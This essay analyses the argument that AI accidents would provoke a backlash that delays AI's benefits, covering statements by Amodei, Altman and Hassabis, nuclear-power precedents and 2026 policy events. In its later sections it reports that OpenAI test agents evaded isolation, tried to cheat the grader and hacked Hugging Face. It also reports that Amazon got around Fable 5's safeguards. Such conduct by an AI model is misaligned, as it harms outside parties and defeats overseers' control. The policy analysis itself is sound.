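# AI lab leaders' argument that safety failures would set back AI progress

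## What the argument says and what it assumes

A serious accident with artificial intelligence, or a serious misuse of it, would turn the public and lawmakers against the technology and delay the good it could do. Work on safety makes such an event less likely, so it protects progress even when it slows a company down for a while. This is the backlash argument, and heads of leading AI companies have made it in whole or in part. The best known of them run companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time:

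- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind the Gemini models.

Safety work here means testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended, blocking misuse, and sometimes delaying a model's release until those protections are in place.

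One of the clearest statements of the argument comes from outside the companies. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear power. On its account, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear energy in the early 1970s, but the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 derailed the industry, and one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. The full text, in Just Security, describes how such a disaster could shatter public trust and lead voters to back heavy rules, which would delay drug discovery and economic growth while China catches up or pulls ahead. It ends by reversing a Silicon Valley slogan: "breaking things is the surest way to put the brakes on progress." Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*,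 a longer CNAS report, repeated the comparison and called risk management a prerequisite for progress. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, instead uses the example of the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reported his warning that commercial pressure could produce a similar disaster and shatter confidence in AI.

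### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Without more safety work, a serious accident or misuse of AI is fairly likely.
2. Such an event would turn the public and lawmakers against AI.
3. Their reaction would be broad and lasting enough to delay AI's beneficial uses as well as its dangerous ones.
4. Safety work lowers the chance of failure by enough to repay the time it costs.

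The event in the first premise could be serious damage caused by an AI system's own behavior or by people using the system. Hassabis named much the same two dangers at an AI summit in February 2026, citing malicious users and an eventual loss of human control (Malay Mail, 2026). Evidence for the premise would come from incident records, near misses, tests of what models can do, and forecasts by skilled forecasters.

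There has been at least one near miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He attaches no probability to this scenario, so it better supports the claim that such a disaster is possible than the claim that it is fairly likely.

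The companies have come to see misuse as a more serious risk. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* said that the help models gave toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, beyond what existing software and internet tools provided, was "still relatively small," though growing rapidly. By June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here," and pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

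The second premise is about politics, and the natural evidence is polls, bills and lawsuits from before and after real disasters. Not every disaster produces a reaction. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that Three Mile Island is a better precedent for an AI disaster than COVID. lc was answering a pessimistic argument then in circulation, that since governments did little to prepare for the next pandemic after COVID killed several million people, an AI disaster would change nothing either. Three Mile Island provoked a fierce reaction even though it did not conclusively kill any particular person. Readers of the post thought the reactions differed because people blame someone for a man-made disaster but not for a natural one.

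If blame is what matters, people have to know that AI did it. Donald Hobson, commenting under the post, imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, others blame terrorists or poor security, and a year later the public is still unsure and news coverage has moved on to other things. The second premise looks weak in that case. It looks strong in the case lc had in mind, where a large technology company sells AI agents that people build into infrastructure and military equipment, the agents kill large numbers of people in plain view, and everyone knows which company made them.

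The size of the accident also matters. Another commenter, Bucky, agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones more likely. The first premise is therefore easiest to defend for minor accidents and the second for major ones, but the argument needs both premises to be about the same accident.

The useful evidence for the third premise is how long past restrictions lasted, how much they covered, and whether the work moved elsewhere. Anthropic warned that delay by governments might end in "knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" and also fails to prevent the risks. But AI is harder to single out than a reactor. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and listed among the standard objections that nuclear weapons are one narrow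 class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. So lawmakers angry about a cyberattack might restrict hacking tools and leave drug discovery alone. They might also find broad restrictions hard to enforce, since anyone can buy the chips and copy the code. In reply, lc argued that the United States had already accepted a large economic loss with nuclear power, and that approval hurdles like those for new medicines would slow AI research even without a global ban.

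Amodei now asks for roughly the same thing as approval before release. He wants mandatory outside testing of frontier models, modeled on aviation safety, with a government power to block the ones that fail. For the argument to hold, the feared reaction must therefore be much heavier than this or much less well aimed. It must also be what actually delays the benefits. According to the same essay, a new drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulators, a delay that has nothing to do with any AI accident.

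The fourth premise combines a technical claim with a claim about cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the technical claim in general terms, arguing that people who build AI can change the size of the risk by how carefully they train models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic hoped to greatly reduce catastrophic risk at a "small and manageable" cost, and reported that its safety research had repeatedly had useful side effects for AI science in general. These judgments come from people who both develop and sell AI. Measurements of failure rates with and without a given safeguard, compared with the weeks or months it adds, would settle the matter.

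### When safety work pays for itself in time

A small sum shows how the premises fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose safety work delays AI's benefits by 0.5 years and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 20% to 10%, and suppose that an accident, if it comes, sets the benefits back by D years. Without the safety work the expected delay is 0.20 × D. With it, the expected delay is 0.5 + 0.10 × D. The two are equal when

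D = 0.5 / (0.20 − 0.10) = 5 years.

| Setback after an accident | Expected delay without safety work | Expected delay with it | Effect of the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | loses 0.3 years |
| 5 years | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | breaks even |
| 8 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | saves 0.3 years |

So two people can agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether the safety work is worth it on grounds of speed alone. On these numbers, it isn't worth it for someone who expects the public to calm down within two years, but it is for someone who expects something like a lost decade.

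The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If only half of serious accidents provoked any setback, it would rise from 5 years to 10. If the safety work delayed AI's benefits by five weeks rather than six months, it would fall to about one year. Longer slowdowns are harder to justify this way. Amodei writes of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the benefits were delayed as long, even safety work that removed the whole 20% risk would save time on average only if the setback it prevented were longer than 5 to 10 years. Amodei also has other reasons for wanting the extra time.

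One large omission from the calculation is the harm of the accident itself, which counts only through the political response. If the calculation included deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, safety work would be worth doing even if an accident delayed AI progress for a much shorter time.

The calculation also ignores competition by treating the industry as one actor, though one company's care may do little to prevent another's accident. If a company accounts for a quarter of the total risk and halves its own share, the overall chance of an accident falls only from 20% to 17.5%. If that care delays the company by half a year, an accident would have to cause a 20-year setback for the delay to break even. The company's rivals benefit from the lower risk without losing any time. According to Malay Mail, when Hassabis was asked in February 2026 whether he could slow down, he said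 that his company could contribute but was only one participant among many.

Amodei has two answers to this. One is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which good practice spreads by imitation. In the second of his pacing essays, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. The other is coordination, so that every company bears the burden at once. This idea has support inside the laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

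### Arguments that are easy to confuse with it

The simplest reason for safety work is that accidents hurt people. That reason would hold even if the public and lawmakers did not react to an accident, so it does not depend on the second or third premise. The backlash argument adds a reason for people who mainly want AI to arrive quickly. The CNAS commentary, for example, addressed an administration whose declared aim was American dominance in AI, and argued that the administration would lose the lead if a disaster occurred.

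The backlash argument is about accidents that society survives and then reacts to. It doesn't cover extinction, which would leave nobody to hold a hearing or pass a law. In May 2023 Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). Amodei signed too, according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. The two concerns can lead to different practical advice. Somebody who reasons only from backlash should refuse any safety measure that takes more time than it is likely to save, whereas somebody who fears extinction might accept decades of delay. Amodei makes a related distinction between AI as a threat to public safety, like aircraft or cars, and AI as a threat to humanity, which might call for much more aggressive rules.

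Some people hope for a warning shot, a limited accident that reveals a larger danger and leads to needed rules before something worse happens. They agree with the company heads that an accident would provoke a strong reaction, but they count that reaction as a benefit. Which side is right depends on what the rules would look like, not just on whether lawmakers respond.

### Two things called backlash

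The word "backlash" is also ambiguous, because Amodei uses it in two nearly opposite senses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he says that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate on AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He writes that a backlash was then inevitable, and that by 2025 politics had swung toward AI's opportunities. This is a backlash against AI safety, in which people are hostile to those who warn of the risks or propose strong rules, and it makes restrictions on AI less likely.

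In the backlash argument, "backlash" means public hostility, lawsuits or restrictions aimed at AI or its makers. Amodei also uses the word this way in a footnote to the same essay about how worried the public is. He says there that the backlash gives him hope for a consensus on addressing risks, although he thinks some of the worry, such as that over water use, is misguided. So he doesn't treat every public reaction against AI as a loss. Backlash can also arise without an accident. Amodei sees hostility to datacenters, the buildings that house AI's computers, as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he's right, preventing accidents won't reduce that part of the backlash.

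## What Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and others have said

In the statements below, the company heads talk far more about the danger of AI than about how the public would react to an accident. Most of them say that a serious accident or misuse is a real possibility, and several add that safety work can prevent it. They mostly leave the two premises about politics unstated.

### Anthropic and Amodei

Anthropic came closest to making the whole argument in October 2024, when *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It explicitly warned that "knee-jerk regulation" would slow AI down, but did not say for how long. The phrase presumably implies that frightened lawmakers would be reacting to a disaster, but the only cause Anthropic names is slow policymaking.

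Anthropic proposed an early, modest law. Companies would have to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and someone would check that the published claims were true. The plans would resemble Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Because a company could publish a weak plan, the law would also need to reward strong ones. Anthropic wanted the law kept simple because it worried about a backlash against AI safety if people came to associate necessary regulation with "burdensome or illogical rules."

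The eighteen months ended in spring 2026. By then California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, according to Amodei, and the company was pressing for a federal standard.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the good AI could do, Amodei explained why he spends so much time on the risks. He called them "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He argued that market forces will advance the technology and many of its benefits whatever he does, "unless the risks derail everything," whereas people's choices can greatly change how likely the risks are. He also thought that an AI company praising AI can sound like a propagandist.

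"Derail everything" could equally refer to a political reaction or to the catastrophe itself. In the same essay, Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators among advances that work well but have had less impact because of "regulations or misplaced fears." That passage is about how human institutions will limit even a very intelligent AI, not about what follows an accident. At most, the two remarks together imply something like the backlash argument.

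In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned of a backlash against AI safety. He wrote that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash." He predicted a similar reaction to laws that force companies to run time-wasting tests without making anyone safer, which he called "safety theater". Someone who held both this view and the view that safety failures would set back AI progress would want precautions strong enough to prevent a disaster but not so burdensome that companies and lawmakers reject them.

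Amodei gave the cost of one such precaution. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. They add little or nothing to the years of delay in the calculation above, so a safeguard like this could be worth having for the sake of speed even if the public forgave an accident quickly. But Amodei worried that companies might drop their classifiers to save money, and said that no single company could solve that problem voluntarily.

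He was much less open to slowing down. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. He thought at most a slight slowdown was possible, if democracies denied those states advanced chips and the machines that make them. The democracies would then gain a lead of a few years and could use some of it to build more carefully.

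By June 2026 he wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that he had favored transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have missed them. He said Anthropic had repeatedly seen this with its own voluntary rules: a fixed list of requirements can easily end up with 95% of the compliance effort going into things that hardly matter. With the risks now visible, he proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. The proposal had these main parts:

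- A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or deter a model's release, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism.
- Companies would have to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

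For medicines that AI helps to discover, however, he worried more that regulation would slow progress than that it would miss risks. He wanted regulators to decide now what it would take to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests.

His most direct comment on public hostility is in the same essay, where he described "a remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI" and counted it among the reasons policymakers had become unusually open to acting. He rejected the industry's view that AI merely needs better marketing. His view fits badly with the third premise, because he expected public concern to bring sensible rules, and therefore AI's benefits, sooner. He also feared that this concern could "descend into formless anger and violence." That fear could support the backlash argument, but he advised preventing such an outcome by turning the concern into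 constructive policy.

In July 2026, NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* reported that Amodei had called in June for the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. It also listed him and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories of Pacing the Frontier, the July statement by AI company employees.

In September Amodei made the case himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both are reasons to fear AI itself, and they would hold even if the public never heard about either development. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act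 coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could now learn something from studying models, and he wanted to give them time to do it.

Pacing in his sense has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished models. There is a precedent in finance, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. This needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.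 Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. It keeps the testing and adds requirements for risk assessment, the embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," and pacing itself. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He had raised the same objection in January, though he had since changed his mind about slowing. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that the backlash argument alone could not justify.

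### Altman

Altman moved in the same direction during 2026, but he asks the public for something that Amodei doesn't. In July he said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. He called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally." He asserts only the premise about danger. Hardening would presumably mean things like repairing vulnerable software before a stronger model can attack it, and it would be useful whatever voters thought of AI.

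Altman went further in September, when he told Axios at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina that he suspects "from here on, we are going to be paced by" progress on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended). This is closer to a forecast than a proposal, since Altman expects releases to wait until the controls are good enough, whereas Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on a speed. Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing, but Altman told Axios that he wouldn't rest the case on one incident. He based his caution on the general speed of progress, and said "we are just sailing in unknown waters." In the same month, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

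On September 15, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Altman said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology." The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reported that he wanted to investigate each accident thoroughly and learn from it, as aviation does, and that AI companies should be willing to slow down if safety and monitoring fell behind capabilities. He accepted that the world should fear both a loss of control and the concentration of AI in a few companies' hands.

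Yet on the same stage Altman said he was "very confident" that the industry could do this safely. *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle, took him to mean without significant harm to people at large. The two remarks are compatible on that reading, because the industry will have small accidents but can still avoid very harmful ones. But his confidence weakens the first premise, because the more certain the industry is to avoid a disaster anyway, the less time additional safety work can save.

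Amodei and Altman both use the aviation comparison, but they emphasize different parts of it. Amodei wants an inspection before the aircraft flies, with a government able to ground it. At Dreamforce, Altman emphasized the investigation after a crash, and he named the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States. Learning from crashes works well when each one is small enough to survive and leaves evidence. It also assumes that passengers keep flying during the investigation, which the backlash argument denies.

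Altman was blunter in an October interview with Politico. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reported that when asked how his view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits and for people having agency. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he thought it would require severe limits on access and he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. He said to accept "bounded risks" but not "the really catastrophic risk."

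Like the backlash argument, this assumes that heavy restrictions would deprive people of a great deal. But Altman asks people not to turn on AI over limited failures, because he thinks a world without any such failures would be worse. If the backlash argument is right about the public, people will be least willing to grant his request just after an accident, when it matters most. If they do as he asks, only a catastrophe could set AI back, and companies could focus their safety work on preventing one. None of these remarks is a prediction of how the public would behave.

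It isn't obvious which risks Altman would accept. He put "major hacks" among the things he wouldn't give up AI's benefits to eliminate, but the botnet that Amodei fears would also be a hack. Altman could reasonably call that botnet catastrophic, but then the difference between acceptable and unacceptable hacks is their size, which nobody may know until a hack is over. He also described bounded risks as "risks that we understand," a month after telling Axios that the industry was in unknown waters. By that description, the less companies understand their models, the fewer risks count as bounded.

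Altman accepts some accidents but does not oppose regulation. In August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI backed a California law that requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report any loss of control of a model. It also asked for the law to cover monitoring during development. The following month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House agreement on voluntary standards. Amodei's proposal goes further because it would let a regulator block the release of a finished model.

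### Hassabis and others

Hassabis's statements support a weaker claim, that a good future with AI depends on making it safe. Neither his February 2026 warning about misuse and loss of control nor the extinction statement he signed in 2023 links an accident to lost public support. Like Hassabis, Amodei accepts that no company can pace the industry alone, but he looks for a first step that one company can take by itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to Altman's and Amodei's calls for pacing by telling developers to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission," The News International reported.

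Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresaw "sovereign agents" in a memo reported by Axios. These AI systems would have no human owner, and their weights would not sit in any one place where a person could switch them off. They might do things that people will one day consider crimes. If backlash depends on having someone to blame, as readers of lc's post suggested, such an agent might provoke less of it than a company's product would, though people might instead blame every AI company, including the careful ones.

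The table shows how much of the backlash argument each statement contains.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Explicit or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Delay may bring hasty rules that hamper progress | Slower progress explicit; accident implied |
| Amodei | 2024 | Risks stand between people and a good future with AI | Implied at most |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Extreme proposals and useless rules cause backlash | Explicit, but about backlash against AI safety |
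| Amodei | June 2026 | Frontier models need binding tests; public concern can help | Danger explicit; backlash mostly welcome |
| Amodei | September and November 2026 | AI development must slow so that safety can keep up | Danger and value of safety work explicit |
| Altman | July 2026 | Development may need pacing while society hardens | Danger explicit |
| Altman | September 2026 | Safety will set the pace; some accidents are unavoidable | Danger explicit |
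| Altman | October 2026 | Accept bounded risks, refuse catastrophic ones | Cost of restrictions explicit; asks for tolerance |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | Misuse and loss of control are the main dangers | Danger explicit; dependence of benefits on safety implied |

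## Do accidents set a technology back? Nuclear power and the events of 2026

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that accidents held back. Its history supports the second premise, that accidents turn people and governments against a technology, better than the third, that this reaction causes a broad and lasting delay.

### Three reactor accidents

The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 provoked strong reactions from the public and regulators, which hurt the American and Japanese nuclear industries' profits and slowed their growth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article about insuring AI companies, adds that these accidents and Chernobyl strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries where nothing had gone wrong, such as Germany and Switzerland.

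American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Utilities had already canceled dozens of orders before the accident, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. So the accident can't have caused the drop in orders. It probably helps explain why orders took about three decades to return, and the stricter safety rules that followed made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to finish.

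Regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. Utilities then completed many of the reactors they had begun. The number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990, and the electricity they produced more than doubled. Measured by output, the benefits of nuclear power suffered no setback for at least a decade. The country lost the reactors that nobody ordered, but the accident was responsible for only some of those.

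Fukushima is better evidence for the third premise, because Japan was running its 54 reactors normally and planning more. They supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and by the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted. Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and the last three in April 2023. The accident wasn't the only cause of the German closures, since Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures in 2010.

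Other countries reacted much less. China froze approvals for new plants for about a year and a half after Fukushima, then resumed building. After Chernobyl, Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and had shut its last reactors by 1990, but neighboring France completed more than a dozen new ones. How long an accident delays a technology seems to depend at least as much on a country's politics as on the accident.

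### How the nuclear industry policed itself

The accident at Three Mile Island also led American nuclear companies to watch one another. They realized that they were "hostages of each other," because one careless operator could ruin them all. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

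The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades their operators and spreads good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to help set premiums. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective example of self-regulation. It also needed a government that could revoke a license and might impose tougher rules at any time.

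A reaction of this kind makes the next accident less likely without stopping the technology. It also applies to a careful company's careless rivals. If an AI disaster produced an institute like this and little else, the setback might be small. Trout expects a larger setback if AI companies wait for a disaster before they police each other. He writes that consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation, and he wants the government to require insurance that would push the companies to start sooner. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in that remedy.

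### Where the comparison fails

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear power make a long setback less likely for AI. A country that closes its reactors can burn coal or gas instead, but some of AI's many uses have no equally good substitute, so broad restrictions on AI would upset many more people.

AI developers are also harder to restrain. Hatz lists differences that researchers have raised, including the large part that private organizations play in building AI, its fast and uncertain development, and its digital form, which makes it hard to detect. A new reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so a few years of political doubt can end a project. AI companies release new models every few months and could resume quickly once a restriction ended.

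International rivalry also discourages restrictions on AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China in which there would be no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Governments have competed this way over nuclear weapons, but much less over nuclear electricity.

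AI is easier to stop in one respect, though, because a company can withdraw a model from every customer at once, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest AI equivalent to a reactor accident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had unintentionally given some of its agents impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would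 grade the test so that they could cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a large intrusion that did limited damage. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The public could blame OpenAI only because the company had identified itself.

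The incident also provides some of the missing evidence for the fourth premise, that safety work prevents enough failures to justify the resources it uses. OpenAI had not applied ChatGPT's protections to this test. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the test, and found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the break-in.

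That monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That is substantial, but probably a much smaller loss than halting research after a failure.

### What followed, and what the break-in caused

The main events after OpenAI's disclosure were these:

- By July 22, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents.
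- On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier statement.
- On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

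The companies kept releasing frontier models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping." Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

California's lawsuit is a direct result of the break-in. It is also narrow, since it seeks to hold one company responsible for one event.

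OpenAI paused because of the break-in and because of evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's own rules already required a pause in the second case, and the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 30 Altman was already saying the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until August 7, so the break-in probably caused at least the first part of the delay.

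A safety failure delayed AI research because the company had to repair its own systems. Voters and lawmakers did not impose that pause. The backlash argument leaves out this kind of delay, which gives a company a reason to invest in safety even if the public never reacts.

The link to Pacing the Frontier is looser. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described widespread alarm inside the companies about the break-in. But the statement's text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, begins with the prospect of automating AI research, which Anthropic had warned about in June. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, though Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no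 sign of support from Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg at the time.

The same accident can evidently lead people to ask for opposite things. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, wanted fewer restrictions. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that leading American models had refused to help analyze the attack because the request looked too much like hacking. He told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that defenders needed open models without such limits.

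### The White House accord

The accord was the federal government's most visible response. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) connects it to a series of safety failures. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) lists some of the others: Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked three organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

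OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to stronger internal controls, an independent auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the audits. These commitments are voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Trump called the accord "morally binding." On the same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and said the companies had also agreed to address local opposition to datacenters by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. Amodei later welcomed the accord for encouraging other companies to take steps like Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

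The accord somewhat resembles the nuclear industry's self-regulation, but it lacks an insurer that can refuse coverage or a regulator that can revoke a license. It allows for laws later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned," which is close to the backlash argument. If the accord was a backlash against AI, it was a very mild one.

### A resignation that drew more attention

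The effects of the break-in are hard to separate from those of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, quit in September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's head of alignment science then put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Many members of Congress called for new rules. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

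A warning from an employee seems to have stirred the public more than the accident did, although Washington was already worried about the break-in, which may have made the warning more believable. Axios also reported that earlier hostility to AI had mostly concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and datacenters, and that the companies' worst case was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. The companies do fear a backlash, but much of what they fear could happen without any accident.

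Attributing two other decisions to the break-in would be a mistake. In early August the White House finished a framework for voluntary testing of frontier models, but Trump had ordered it in June, as Semafor reported. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

### A model withdrawn without an accident

The government took its harshest action of the year before the break-in. In June, Amazon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model for hacking. The Trump administration responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own employees.

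Kahn and Forlini reported that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for judging such failures. Nolan wrote that the suspension lasted several weeks. Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on July 9.

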